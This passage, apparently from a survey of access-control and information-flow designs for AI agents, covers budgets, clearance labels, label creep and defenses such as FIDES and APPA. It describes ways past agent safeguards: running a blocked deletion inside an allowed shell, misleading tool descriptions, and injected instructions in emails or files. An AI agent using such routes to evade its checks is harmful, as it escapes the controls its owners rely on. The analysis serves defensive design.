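- c(payroll) + c(doctor) > B
- c(health) + c(accountant) > B

Adding the first two inequalities shows that the four charges total at most 2B, but adding the last two shows that they total more than 2B. No charges can satisfy all four inequalities, not even fractional or negative ones. A charge can record how sensitive payroll data is in general, but not that it is harmless to the accountant and harmful to the doctor.

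### Chvátal and Hammer's theorem

The same contradiction appears in work by Chvátal and Hammer (1975), in *Aggregation of Inequalities in Integer Programming*, which they published in its final form in 1977. They wanted to know when one inequality could replace many in an optimisation problem made up of yes-or-no decisions. Let xᵢ be 1 if a session includes action i and 0 if it does not. A bad pair is then the inequality xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1, and a budget is

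c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ B

Their question, in these terms, is when a single budget permits exactly the same sets of actions as a list of bad pairs.

Chvátal and Hammer represented the list as a conflict graph, which has a point for each action and a line between the two actions in each bad pair. If one budget can replace the list, the graph is called a threshold graph. They proved that a graph is a threshold graph exactly when no four of its points form any of three patterns.

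*The Lexicographic Method for the Threshold Cover Problem* (2019) combines the patterns into one condition. A single budget is impossible if there are four actions a, b, c and d such that a–b and c–d are bad pairs but a–d and b–c are permitted. The other two pairs, a–c and b–d, determine which pattern it is:

| Pattern | Are a–c and b–d bad? | Office example of the bad pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate lines (2K₂) | neither | payroll–doctor, health–accountant |
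| Path (P₄) | one of them | doctor–payroll, payroll–website, website–health |
| Cycle (C₄) | both | payroll and health, each with two different public websites |

The cycle is the most awkward pattern for a budget, because it arises from the most basic rule of multilevel security. With two secret files and two public outlets, each file must exceed the budget when combined with either outlet, but the two files together must fit within it, as must the two outlets. No assignment of points to the four actions achieves this. The designer can avoid the problem by assigning points to properties instead of actions. If having any secret data uses one point, having any public outlet uses one point and the limit is one, a second secret file adds nothing. But someone must first label the files and outlets.

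Chvátal and Hammer also showed that these patterns are the only obstacles. If a conflict graph contains none of them, some action conflicts either with every other action or with none. Set that action aside. The remaining graph contains none of the patterns either, so the same step applies again, until one action is left. Give that action a charge of 1 and set the budget to 1. Then return the others in reverse order:

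- If the returning action conflicts with every action already there, charge it the whole budget, B.
- If it conflicts with none of them, double the existing charges, raise the budget to 2B + 1, and charge the new action 1.

Suppose the firm wants only to keep payroll and health records off the public website. Payroll starts at 1, with a budget of 1. Health is added next and doesn't conflict with payroll, so payroll rises to 2, the budget rises to 3, and health gets 1. The website conflicts with both, so it gets 3. Payroll and health together total 3, which is within the budget, but the website with either totals at least 4.

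Equivalently, a single budget can replace a list exactly when the actions can be ranked so that each one has all the conflicts of any action below it, leaving aside any conflict between the two. Payroll and health records break this condition because each has a conflict that the other lacks.

Few conflict graphs are threshold graphs, the kind that a single budget can replace. Chvátal and Hammer show that n actions have at most n! × 2ⁿ⁻¹ threshold graphs, out of 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible conflict graphs, which is less than 2% for eight actions. Real lists are not random, so this figure does not predict how often a firm's list would qualify. But two unrelated bad pairs are enough to rule out a single budget, and a firm that worries about both leaks and lost backups is likely to have them.

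### How many budgets a list needs

A firm can also enforce several budgets at once. The threshold dimension of a list is the smallest number of budgets that together permit exactly what the list permits. *Bounding threshold dimension* (Francis, Majumder and Mathew, 2022) defines it on the graph of permitted pairs, but the number of budgets is the same. The office needs three budgets. Actions not shown in a row use none of that budget.

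| Budget | Charges | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | read payroll 2, send to doctor 1, send to website 1 | 2 |
| Health | read health 2, send to accountant 1, send to website 1 | 2 |
| Files | edit project files 1, delete backups 1 | 1 |

Each of the bad pairs payroll–doctor, health–accountant and edit–delete needs its own budget, so two budgets are not enough. Any two of these pairs form the pattern of two separate lines, so a single budget that forbade both would also forbid something harmless.

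Chandran and Sahoo (2026), in *Parameterized algorithms for representing graphs as intersections of threshold graphs*, prove a rule for lists in which every bad pair has one action from each of two groups, such as sources and sinks. The number of budgets needed equals the size of the smallest set of actions that includes at least one from every bad pair. In the office, those actions can be reading payroll records, reading health records and editing project files. A computer can find this number quickly even for a long list.

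Source–sink lists favour categories. A single budget can cover the conflicts of only one action in such a list, and one category can always cover the same conflicts. A category can also cover a whole block, so it may replace many budgets. The following table compares the forms for the office and three lists of twenty actions:

| Policy | Bad pairs | Alternative ceilings | Budgets | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
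| Office agent | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Ten separate bad pairs | 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| Two groups of ten that must not mix | 100 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| One action that conflicts with the other 19 | 19 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Chvátal and Hammer give an upper limit on the number of budgets needed to replace any list of pairs. Their method takes a permitted set with as many actions as possible and creates one budget for each action outside it. The office's largest permitted set has five of the eight actions, so this method gives three budgets. However, some lists need nearly as many budgets as there are actions.

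Finding the exact number of budgets needed is hard. Fast methods can decide whether one or two are enough, but for three, or any larger fixed number, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large list. *The Hardness of Approximating the Boxicity, Cubicity and Threshold Dimension* (Adiga, Bhowmick and Chandran, 2009) shows that, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false, no fast method can guarantee even an estimate within a factor of about √n for n actions. *Graph Products Revisited* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2012) later strengthened this to a tight bound.

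These results concern the worst cases. Chandran and Sahoo give a method that comes close to the best answer when, apart from a few exceptions, the actions fall into separate groups that must not mix, as the tools of different departments might. A firm also has little reason to insist on the exact minimum number of budgets, since it can create one for each troublesome action and accept a few more than necessary.

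### Clearances and order dimension

Some firms may want to do the reverse and turn an existing system of clearances into budgets. The number of budgets they need depends on the order dimension of the labels. This is the smallest number of complete rankings such that one label is at or below another exactly when every ranking places it at or below the other.

Military levels without categories form a single ranking, so their order dimension is 1. The labels {payroll} and {health} are incomparable, so they need two rankings, one with payroll higher and one with health higher. The office labels described earlier, with three levels and two categories, have dimension 3.

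Adiga and colleagues connect this number to budgets. For any partial order, they construct a graph whose threshold dimension equals the order dimension. They do not mention security, but the graph can naturally be interpreted as a clearance rule under which a session chooses one clearance and may then read any file at or below it. The number of budgets needed to enforce that rule is therefore the order dimension of the labels.

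For three levels with one file at each, a single budget of 20 is enough:

| Level | Charge for reading the file | Charge for choosing the clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 | 19 |
| Internal | 2 | 17 |
| Confidential | 4 | 13 |

A session with the internal clearance uses 17 units of the budget for the clearance and the remaining 3 to read the public and internal files, so it cannot read the confidential file. The budget is too small for any session to hold two clearances. Lower clearances have higher charges so that less of the budget is left for reading. The charge for each file must also exceed the combined charges for all the files below it, so the total charge for reading every file up to a given level more than doubles with each new level. These charges are strange if they are supposed to represent risk.

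Order dimension can be large even when each restriction is simple. Suppose a firm has ten clients and ten advisers. Each client's file may go to every adviser except one, who works for that client's main rival, and each adviser is excluded from exactly one file. The firm needs ten rankings because each ranking can block only one forbidden pair. A ranking that blocked two would be circular, as in the payroll and health records example.

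### What a list of pairs cannot express

There are also budgets that no list of pairs can reproduce. Meta's Rule of Two sets a budget of two points and counts one point for each of three properties, so it permits any two of them but not all three. A list of forbidden pairs would have to be empty to permit every pair, and an empty list would also permit all three properties together. To match the rule, the list needs an entry that forbids the combination of all three.

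With more properties, the list can become very long. A budget that allows any four of ten properties takes one line, but the equivalent list must include all 252 sets of five. Sperner proved in 1928 that a list for ten properties can't be longer than this if no entry contains another. For n properties, the maximum length is the number of ways to choose half of them, rounding down if n is odd. With twelve properties it is 924.

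Suppose there are ten properties and no entry in the list contains another. The properties can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. An entry with k properties fills the first k places in k! × (10 − k)! of those orders. This number is smallest when k is 5, so each entry takes up at least 5! × 5! = 14,400 orders. No order can begin with two different entries, since one would then contain the other. The list can therefore have at most 3,628,800 ÷ 14,400 = 252 entries.

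Enough budgets can match any list. Each entry becomes one budget, which assigns one point to each action in the entry and sets the limit one point below the number of those actions. A policy therefore never needs more budgets than list entries. But Francis and colleagues point out that some yes-or-no rules need exponentially many budgets, and a counting argument shows that some monotone policies do too. With 32 tools, there are about 601 million sets of 16, and any selection of those sets can serve as a list. That gives at least 2^601,000,000 different policies. There are at most 2^(32 × 32) = 2^1,024 different budgets on 32 tools, by a standard result, so some policies need more than 580,000 budgets.

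Once a list includes triples or larger sets, it is also harder to tell whether one budget can replace it. For pairs, a designer only has to look for a contradiction between two permitted pairs and two forbidden ones. Chvátal and Hammer cite examples by Winder that have no contradiction of that size but do have a longer one that rules out a budget. For any given length, there is a rule whose shortest contradiction is longer than that.

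Ceilings and lists of forbidden sets can express only monotone policies. A budget can also express non-monotone ones if some actions subtract points from the total. For example, if deleting files adds one point, writing to the audit log subtracts one and the total may not exceed zero, an agent may delete files only if it can also write to the log.

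## Who assigns the ranks and how reliable they are

The office agent was easy to label because each of its eight actions does one thing. Many real tools do very different things depending on their arguments. With a tool that runs shell commands, an agent can list a folder (`ls`) or delete the firm's backups (`rm -rf /backups`). A single label for the tool would give both commands the same rank, which would be too high for the listing or too low for the deletion.

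A guard can label each call separately based on its arguments, but it can miss some actions. Codex, for example, has a rule that rejects forced deletions or sends them to a reviewer. *AuthorityLens* describes how an agent can bypass this rule by starting an ordinary shell, which the rule allows, and typing the same command into it, which the rule doesn't check. The deletion then happens without review inside the project folder, although Codex's sandbox still protects files elsewhere.

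Agents' actions also cause different kinds of harm, whereas the American classification levels for documents all measure one kind, the damage from disclosure. An agent might delete the last backup of a project, publish an employee's sick note, or order $15,000 of paper that nobody needs. The firm knows what the paper cost and can estimate the cost of redoing the project, but it can't make the sick note private again by paying. Charging for expected losses works best for harms that are already measured in money.

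A partial order can leave deletion, disclosure and spending incomparable, so nobody has to decide which is worst. A numerical budget requires someone to compare them, because it adds their scores into one total.

### Overclassification

Governments have struggled for decades to rank documents, which should be easier than ranking agents' actions. In 1997 a US commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that federal secrets are "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret", as Government Executive's *Panel* (1997) reported. Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious Classification System*, recalled that some insiders had estimated overclassification at 5–10%, while Rodney McDaniel, a former National Security Council official, thought that only 10% of classification was legitimate.

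Vague levels are part of the trouble. An official must decide whether disclosure would cause "damage" (Confidential), "serious damage" (Secret) or "exceptionally grave damage" (Top Secret). According to the Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification*, 71% of classified information was Secret, 20% Confidential and 9% Top Secret. When most items share the middle level, the ranking does little to separate them. But the commission found no evidence that changing the number of levels would reduce the amount of classification.

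People who assign ranks have incentives to set them high. The commission observed that officials gave more weight to the benefits of classifying a document than to the drawbacks. An official who picks too low a level may get the blame for a leak, while other people bear the consequences of too high a level. Some agencies classified material from newspapers and public broadcasts, on the theory that it could reveal how their analysts worked. The commission quoted Justice Potter Stewart's remark that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified," and thought this excess weakened the protection of the most important secrets.

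More recent inspections suggest that written instructions help less than one might hope. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports that eight of nine guides telling officials how to classify particular kinds of information were deficient. Two did not give a level for each item, and three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. At another agency, the guide met the rules, but none of the employees interviewed used it or knew it existed.

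The inspectors also found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they examined. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so this figure does not measure overclassification. The office's director still called overclassification a longstanding problem, and the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists it among the board's main concerns in 2025.

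### The aggregation problem

A collection can need a higher label than any of its items, even when each item is labelled correctly. Security researchers call this the aggregation problem, and a common example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory. One entry reveals very little, but the whole directory shows how large the agency is and how it is organised. American rules therefore let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals alone.

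A join cannot capture this. If every entry is public, then

public ∨ public ∨ … ∨ public = public

however many entries the agent reads. The designer has to give the collection a higher label of its own and decide how many entries make a collection. A numerical budget handles this case better. If each entry costs one point and the limit is 20, the agent can look up a few colleagues but can't copy the directory.

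Counting the items an agent reads does not help when two are enough to reveal something private. Suppose everyone at the firm can see which days each employee was away, and a public page lists the days when a cancer specialist visits the local clinic. An agent that compares the two may work out who is a patient. Listing them as a forbidden combination could prevent this, but only if somebody thought to do so beforehand.

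### The Yellow Book's risk index

In the 1980s the US government tried to turn ranks into arithmetic. The method appears in the Department of Defense's *Rainbow Books*, a series of computer security manuals named for the colours of their covers. The Yellow Book, from 1985, set out how secure a computer had to be, given the data it held and the people who used it. The Department of Defense defined a risk index as the gap between the two:

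risk index = highest data sensitivity − lowest user clearance

On the Yellow Book's scales, Confidential counted as 2 and Secret as 3, for both data and clearances. Top Secret data counted as 5. If a computer held Top Secret data and its least-cleared user had a Secret clearance, the index was 5 − 3 = 2, and the computer needed a security rating of at least B2. Adding one user with only a Confidential clearance raised the index to 5 − 2 = 3. The required rating then rose to B3, unless the software's developers had suitable clearances.

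The subtraction treats equal gaps as equal risks, but the levels only rank data by sensitivity and don't measure how much more sensitive one level is than another. A computer with Confidential data and uncleared users, who counted as 0, also had an index of 2, although a leak from it would do much less damage than a leak of Top Secret data.

The index also leaves out what users can do. *An Approach to Determining Computer Security Requirements for Navy Systems* treats the gap in clearance as only one of five factors. The others include the communication path between the user and the main system, and how flexibly the user can process data. Someone who can only fill in forms has fewer ways to cause a leak than someone who can write programs, as an agent with a shell can.

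### The cascade problem

The risk index rates one computer at a time. Two computers with acceptable ratings can become unacceptable when someone connects them, which the US National Computer Security Center described in 1987 as the cascade problem. Suppose there are two systems:

| System | Data | Lowest clearance | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Secret and Top Secret | Secret | 5 − 3 = 2 |
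| B | Confidential and Secret | Confidential | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| A and B connected | Confidential to Top Secret | Confidential | 5 − 2 = 3 |

Engineers join them with a link that carries only Secret data, which both systems may hold. An attacker can then move a Top Secret file down in three steps:

1. Defeat A's protection and relabel the file as Secret.
2. Send it over the link, which accepts it as Secret data.
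3. Defeat B's protection and relabel the file as Confidential.

A user with only a Confidential clearance can now read it. Each system was secure enough to separate the levels it handled, but neither was built to separate Top Secret from Confidential.

Labelling mistakes can add up when agents pass work to each other. For example, one agent might summarise payroll records and wrongly label the summary "internal". A second agent, which prepares internal reports for the website, might then wrongly mark the summary as fit to publish. Each mistake lowers the label by one level, and together they make the salaries public. The second agent's decision is less of a safeguard if both agents run the same model. The firm therefore has to review its ranks whenever it connects agents, even if no tool has changed.

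### Labels from platforms, developers and language models

Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a firm start from the orderings that platforms already use instead of inventing every rank itself. GitHub has five roles for people who work on a repository, from least to most access: Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sorts actions into five access levels: List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management.

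People who know the systems well create these orderings, but the orderings are coarse. In Amazon's storage service, adding one file and deleting a whole storage container both count as "Write". Reading the company logo and reading the payroll both count as "Read", so Parkinson and colleagues record sensitivity as a separate property. They chose their own weights of 1, 3 and 9 for reading, writing and administering, since a platform's ordering does not show how many reads are as serious as one write.

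Tool developers also assign labels. The Model Context Protocol lets them mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but an application should not rely on these marks unless it trusts the developer. Government officials have an incentive to overclassify, whereas tool developers have an incentive to understate risk. Tools that trigger fewer prompts are more pleasant to use, so even an honest developer has a reason to describe a tool as harmless, and a malicious developer has a stronger reason.

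Ravindran and Deochake tested how well other evidence can correct a misleading description. They used eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools. The variants kept the original descriptions, so the descriptions could not expose them. When the system could also examine operating-system activity and the effects of trial runs, it judged 14 of the 16 tools correctly (88%). The reported scores imply that it admitted two malicious tools and refused no harmless ones, assuming it could only admit or refuse a tool. Analysing the source code revealed more risky behaviour but also led the system to refuse more of the harmless tools with wide capabilities.

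Language models can label calls faster than people can, and ConLeash relies on one to do so. Li and colleagues report high accuracy for single decisions, but ConLeash is less reliable over a whole session. It made every decision correctly in 96.1% of sessions with one tool server, but in only 82.6% of sessions with several. Apart from sessions that broke a standing order, it did worst in the multi-server sessions that tested whether it noticed a change from ordinary to sensitive data. It got 76.5% of these entirely right, although there were only 17 of them.

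Many of the errors were unnecessary prompts, which arose when the model labelled a call more strictly than an earlier, similar one. An ordinary program checks the model's answers, mainly for form. It rejects a location that is not on the permitted list, but it can't detect a wrong choice from that list. The check on sensitivity is better, because ConLeash uses a stricter label than the model chose if the data's history calls for one.

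The model also turns users' standing orders into rules. It succeeded with 45 of the 48 orders in the user study. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

### Is the internal network safer than the internet?

Some errors are in the order itself, and a perfect labeller would not remove them. ConLeash places the internal network below the external network. A user who approves reading from any website has therefore also approved reading from any internal address, if the other parts of the call match. Whether this makes sense depends on the direction of the data and the kind of harm:

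| Action | Greater risk to secrecy | Greater risk of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Read from a network | internal, because its pages are more often private | external, because strangers can plant instructions |
| Write to a network | external, because outsiders can see the data | internal, because some services obey any local caller |

ConLeash's order fits two of the four cases. In the other two, approval for an external action also covers a riskier internal one. For example, a user who lets the agent fetch public web pages may not expect it to open the office router's settings page, or an internal database that has no password because only staff can reach it. The taint mark helps only if the user has marked those places as sensitive or the model identifies them as sensitive.

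Li and colleagues also let users limit an approval to particular resources, so someone who approves a single website avoids this problem. For broader approvals, a safer order would make the two networks incomparable. The user would sometimes have to answer two prompts instead of one, which seems acceptable.

### AuthorityLens: counting what an agent can bring about

*AuthorityLens*, from September 2026, starts from a list of 599 outcomes instead of from tools. The outcomes include deleting a file outside the project folder, reading a file of passwords and deploying software. For each outcome, it looks for the smallest group of participants that can bring it about. A participant may be the agent, the user or a model that reviews requests. The smallest group has one member if the agent can delete a file without anyone's approval, and two if the user must approve the deletion.

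The study covered 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. Seven of them show how little a mode's name reveals:

| Configuration | Outcomes within reach | One participant is enough | Two are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask | 597 | 318 | 279 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 |
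| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 |

OpenCode's Plan mode should not rank well below its Build mode, although anyone ranking the modes by name would probably put it there. Plan mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary editing tool but leaves it the shell, which can edit the same files. The low rank is roughly right for Gemini's Plan mode, which removes the shell. Codex's Full Access mode differs from its Ask mode mainly because the agent no longer needs the user's approval for the 279 outcomes already possible in Ask mode. It adds only two new outcomes.

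This approach avoids hand ranking when one configuration can reach every outcome that another can and needs no more participants for any of them. The first then has at least as much authority as the second, and nobody has to decide how bad each outcome is. Codex's Ask and Full Access modes can be compared this way.

Many configurations are incomparable in this sense, so ranking them by overall score depends on human judgement. OpenCode reaches 537 outcomes and Gemini's Default mode reaches 552, but the totals do not show which agent is more dangerous, because that depends on which outcomes each one lacks. *AuthorityLens* gives all outcomes equal weight and describes this as a convention for comparison, not a claim that they are equally harmful. The choice of outcomes therefore implicitly determines how much each category counts, and splitting one outcome into ten would give it ten times the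 influence. The list has 146 outcomes about files and 57 about identity and access, so files make up 24% of the score and identity and access less than 10%.

The method also counts every reviewer as one participant, even a user who approves everything without reading it. It considers outcomes one at a time, so it would not reveal that two acceptable outcomes are harmful together. It is most useful for checking whether a restriction has any effect. A firm would still have to decide which outcomes matter most.

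### Wrong weights and wrong labels

Parkinson and colleagues concede that the budget weights in elastic least privilege are arbitrary, but point out that its guarantees hold for any positive weights. The ban on forbidden combinations does not use the weights. A poor choice of weights changes how often the agent has to ask its owner for more budget, and how much authority a given budget allows.

Setting a weight too low is more serious than setting it too high, which mostly causes inconvenience. The guarantee still holds when a weight is too low, but it protects much less. In the earlier example, an agent with a full budget could hold at most 900 units of authority over an hour, counting each permission's weight for every minute. At the proposed weight of 9, that allows a total of 100 minutes of administrator permissions, spread over any number of permissions. If the owner mistakenly sets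 the weight to 1, it allows 900 minutes, and a single lease can last an hour instead of just under seven minutes.

A wrong property label can void the guarantee. Suppose the firm installs a spelling checker whose developer describes it as working entirely on the firm's computers, but it actually sends the text to an outside server. The office agent reads a public page and then the payroll, so its session has two of the three properties in the Rule of Two. Because the spelling checker's label doesn't include the third property, the system lets the agent use it on the payroll. The spelling checker then sends the salaries outside the firm, and no change to the weights or the budget would have prevented this.

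Some property labels are easier to check than weights. For example, whether a program can contact an outside server is a question of fact. Parkinson and colleagues propose that a language model suggest each label and that an ordinary program then test it against the tool's permissions and, where possible, its code. Sensitivity labels are harder to check, because code does not show whether a firm would mind outsiders seeing a document.

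Some errors in property labels are also worse than others. Labeling a tool as able to send data out when it can't makes the system refuse some harmless work, but the opposite error may allow a leak. It is safer to assume that an unfamiliar tool has all three properties until someone shows otherwise, though under the Rule of Two the agent then can't use the tool without approval.

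## Label creep and how much work it blocks

Even with accurate labels, a guard can block harmless work. Suppose the office agent must send the month's payroll to the accountant and post the lunch menu on the firm's public website. It can do both if it posts the menu first. But once it has read the payroll records, the guard blocks it from posting the menu, even though the menu contains no salary information.

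The refusal follows from the way a session's label L changes. Whenever the agent reads something, the guard replaces L with a join:

new L = old L ∨ label of the data

A join is never below either of its parts, so L can rise or stay the same but never fall. The agent may use a sink only while L is at or below the sink's clearance. With the office labels used earlier, a session might go like this:

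| What the agent has read | Session's label | Sinks still available |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | { } | accountant, doctor, public website |
| public pages | { } | accountant, doctor, public website |
| payroll records as well | {payroll} | accountant |
| health records as well | {payroll, health} | none |

By the last row the agent can't even send the payroll to the accountant. This steady loss of options is called label creep. There is some reason for the guard to refuse, because the salaries are in the conversation, the model could put one in the menu, and the guard compares only labels, not the menu's text.

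Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that once the label has closed a sink, no further reading can reopen it, and that the label can change only a limited number of times (at most twice in the office example). Creep therefore always stops, though possibly only after every sink has closed.

### Drifting files and demoted programs

Label creep is older than the lattice models. In 1969 Clark Weissman described the security controls of ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system, which included a "high-water mark". When a user opened a file, the system relabelled it with the highest level that the user had open. Suppose someone writing a Confidential document looks up a word in an unclassified dictionary. The dictionary becomes Confidential. It becomes Secret when a colleague writing a Secret report checks a spelling, and Top Secret when someone preparing the daily intelligence briefing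 consults it. Most of the staff can no longer open the dictionary, even though nobody has put a secret in it. The label on an agent's long-term memory could rise in the same way if every session saved notes to one file.

Integrity labels creep downward. LOMAC (Low Water-Mark Mandatory Access Control), a protection scheme for the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems, demotes a program to the integrity level of the least trustworthy data it has read. For example, a user might open a system settings file in a text editor and then open a downloaded file in the same editor. LOMAC then demotes the editor, which can no longer save changes to the settings file it still has open, and the user may not know why. Under the same rule, an agent that reads a stranger's email while arranging a payment can lose the access it needs to finish the payment.

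### Why language models make creep worse

In ordinary software, the code limits where data can go. If a program copies the menu to a web page and never uses the payroll figures it has also loaded, analysing the code can show that the page contains no salaries. Code analysis can't show this for a language model because, as Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF*, any token of the input (a word or part of a word) may influence any token of the output. The basic design of Costa and colleagues therefore cautiously joins all the labels in the conversation.

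*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this caution is unnecessary in single calls to a model. In open-source programs that insert data into a prompt, 12–14% of the inserted items had no visible effect on the output, so the cautious label is usually right for a single call. An agent's conversation is harder to label because it accumulates the results of earlier calls, many of which may be irrelevant to the current step.

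### The Dynamic Security Control Compositor

Schneider and colleagues apply the same caution before the agent has read anything. The Dynamic Security Control Compositor, from July 2026, is their program, described earlier, for combining the policies of all the tools in a session. Its procedure, the Most Restrictive Set algorithm, merges each part as follows:

| Part of each tool's policy | Merged value |
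|---|---|
| Level of the data it handles (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted) | the highest |
| Security controls, each set to allow, restrict or deny | the strictest setting of each control |
| Ban on sending data outside | in force if any tool has it |
| Permitted network zones | only the zones that every tool permits |
| Maximum length of a session | the shortest |

Each policy also states whether the tool sends data out. The Compositor refuses the session if no zone remains. It also refuses if a tool sends data out while the session bans sending or handles data at Confidential or above. Internal data also cannot leave if any policy forbids crossing the organisation's boundary.

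The Compositor has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session, so a Public tool cannot join a session with a Confidential one. Taint mode drops this requirement and treats everything in the session as having the highest level.

Every merging step takes a maximum, a minimum or an intersection, so no one can weaken a session's protection by adding a tool. Schneider and colleagues call this the monotonicity invariant, and it makes label creep unavoidable.

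They tested every pair and triple of their 16 policies in both modes:

| Combination | Total | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

In clearance mode, a combination passes only if all its policies have the same level. Six of the policies are Confidential, five Internal, three Public and two Restricted, so most pairs mix levels. Schneider and colleagues note that a different set of policies would give different percentages.

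Triples are blocked more often than pairs because each contains three pairs, any of which may be bad. A triple can also fail when all its pairs pass, as in the earlier example of three tools with no common zone, but only at the zone check. The test policies list no zones, so in both modes the permitted triples are exactly those whose pairs all pass, and a plain list of bad pairs would have blocked the same triples. Schneider and colleagues stop at sets of three, but the same rules would block 99.9% of sets of five policies in clearance mode and 82% in taint mode, because larger sets contain more pairs.

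The counts also give every combination equal weight, whereas real tasks use some combinations constantly and others never. Keeping an isolated laboratory from posting to Slack blocks no useful work, but other restrictions would block a lot. Of the 32 tools, 22 imitate those of a coding agent, and clearance mode does not let that agent read a file and run a shell command in the same session, because the file reader is Confidential and the shell is Restricted. Neither mode lets it read a file and search the web. The email policy conflicts with every other policy in both modes, so an agent could not read a wiki page and email it to a colleague. Schneider and colleagues ran no tasks, so their percentages do not measure lost work, but clearance mode would probably prevent a coding agent from doing most of its job.

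While the agent works, the Compositor also looks up the label of each item the agent actually reads, and ends the session if the agent then tries to send sensitive data out. In one example, an agent reads public documents, queries a product catalogue and posts a summary to Slack without being stopped. Yet the test policies class the tools for reading documents and querying databases as Confidential, so the merging step would have refused this session in either mode.

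Schneider and colleagues defend the strictness by arguing that a firm can recover from a wrongful block but not from a leak. The Compositor reports which policy caused the refusal, so somebody can correct that policy. They also suggest dividing long tasks into shorter sessions. The argument is persuasive if blocks are occasional. It is weaker if they are frequent, because each correction needs the owner of the blocking policy, who may work in another department and has little to gain from relaxing it. Dividing a task is safe only if each new session starts with the label of the data it inherits. The Compositor does not require a starting label and defaults to Public if nobody supplies one.

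### FIDES: keeping data out of the conversation

Costa and colleagues ran tasks to compare their basic design, in which one label covers the whole conversation, with FIDES, which is designed to keep that label from rising. When a tool returns data that would raise the label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send three emails to a colleague on Slack. The agent calls the email tool, receives the variable name `#read_emails_0`, and asks the Slack tool to send that variable's contents. The emails never enter the conversation, so any instructions in them can't reach the model, and the session's label doesn't change. The variable keeps its own label, which the guard checks when the agent uses the variable.

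Sometimes the task requires a model to read a variable's contents. FIDES can pass the variable to a second model that has no tools, for example to summarize it, and store the answer in another variable. If the agent's next step depends on the contents, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, FIDES can restrict the second model to "yes" or "no". The label then records the answer's type. As a form of endorsement, a policy may let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email, because one bit leaves little room for an instruction.

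The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed in the four domains of AgentDojo when nobody was attacking them.

| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| One label for the conversation | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four domains, a single label cut the completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES brought it back to 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's advantage over the single label grew from 8 to 16 points. Both models are now old, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes with variables. These mistakes explain FIDES's poor result in the travel domain, where the single label did no harm because the policies let many tools run in an untrusted session.

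A careful firm would want to block some of the lost work. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which would let an attacker who could edit the file direct the agent. With the policy checks on, no attack in the tests achieved anything that the policies forbade.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with variables for untrusted data only. They did not create variables for confidential data or enforce restricted answer types, and the office agent would need both. The results therefore don't show how much work FIDES would restore after an agent reads the payroll. The second model can also be deceived, for example by an email that tells it to return an empty summary.

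FIDES is designed to control only direct copying. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested it on 40 scenarios in which data influenced what an agent did without being copied, and FIDES's labels were too narrow to catch 23 of them. In another 140 scenarios, the data had no effect on the outcome, but FIDES still flagged 94 because its labels were too broad. The paper's own method missed three of the 40 and wrongly flagged one of the 140.

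### Separate branches and separate agents

Another remedy is to delegate the risky reading. In APPA, the agent can start a temporary branch with a copy of its conversation and label. When the branch reads the untrusted page, only the branch's label changes. It then returns an answer in a format the main agent fixed beforehand, such as a ticket number and one of several severity levels.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which a sub-agent returns its answer sealed and labelled. The main agent's label rises only if it opens the answer. Unlike the second model in FIDES, this sub-agent can use tools, within the limits of its own label.

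Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office scenarios. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 88% of its runs with branches and 56.5% without them. No attack succeeded in either case. They report that two versions of FIDES completed fewer than half of the runs. But those versions had no rules for several things the scenarios tested, such as sending a document exactly once, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether branches are better than variables.

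A fixed format does not make an answer true, so a deceived branch can still report an urgent fault as minor. Even a short answer can reveal something confidential, so whoever runs the system has to decide how to label the answer. Discarding a branch also does not reverse actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

A firm can make the separation permanent by dividing work among several agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread through such teams. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, marked some calls as sensitive, and distributed the calls among the agents. An agent's label rose when it made a sensitive call or received a message from an agent with the higher label. They measured the loss as the share of tool calls that were sensitive or were made under the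 higher label.

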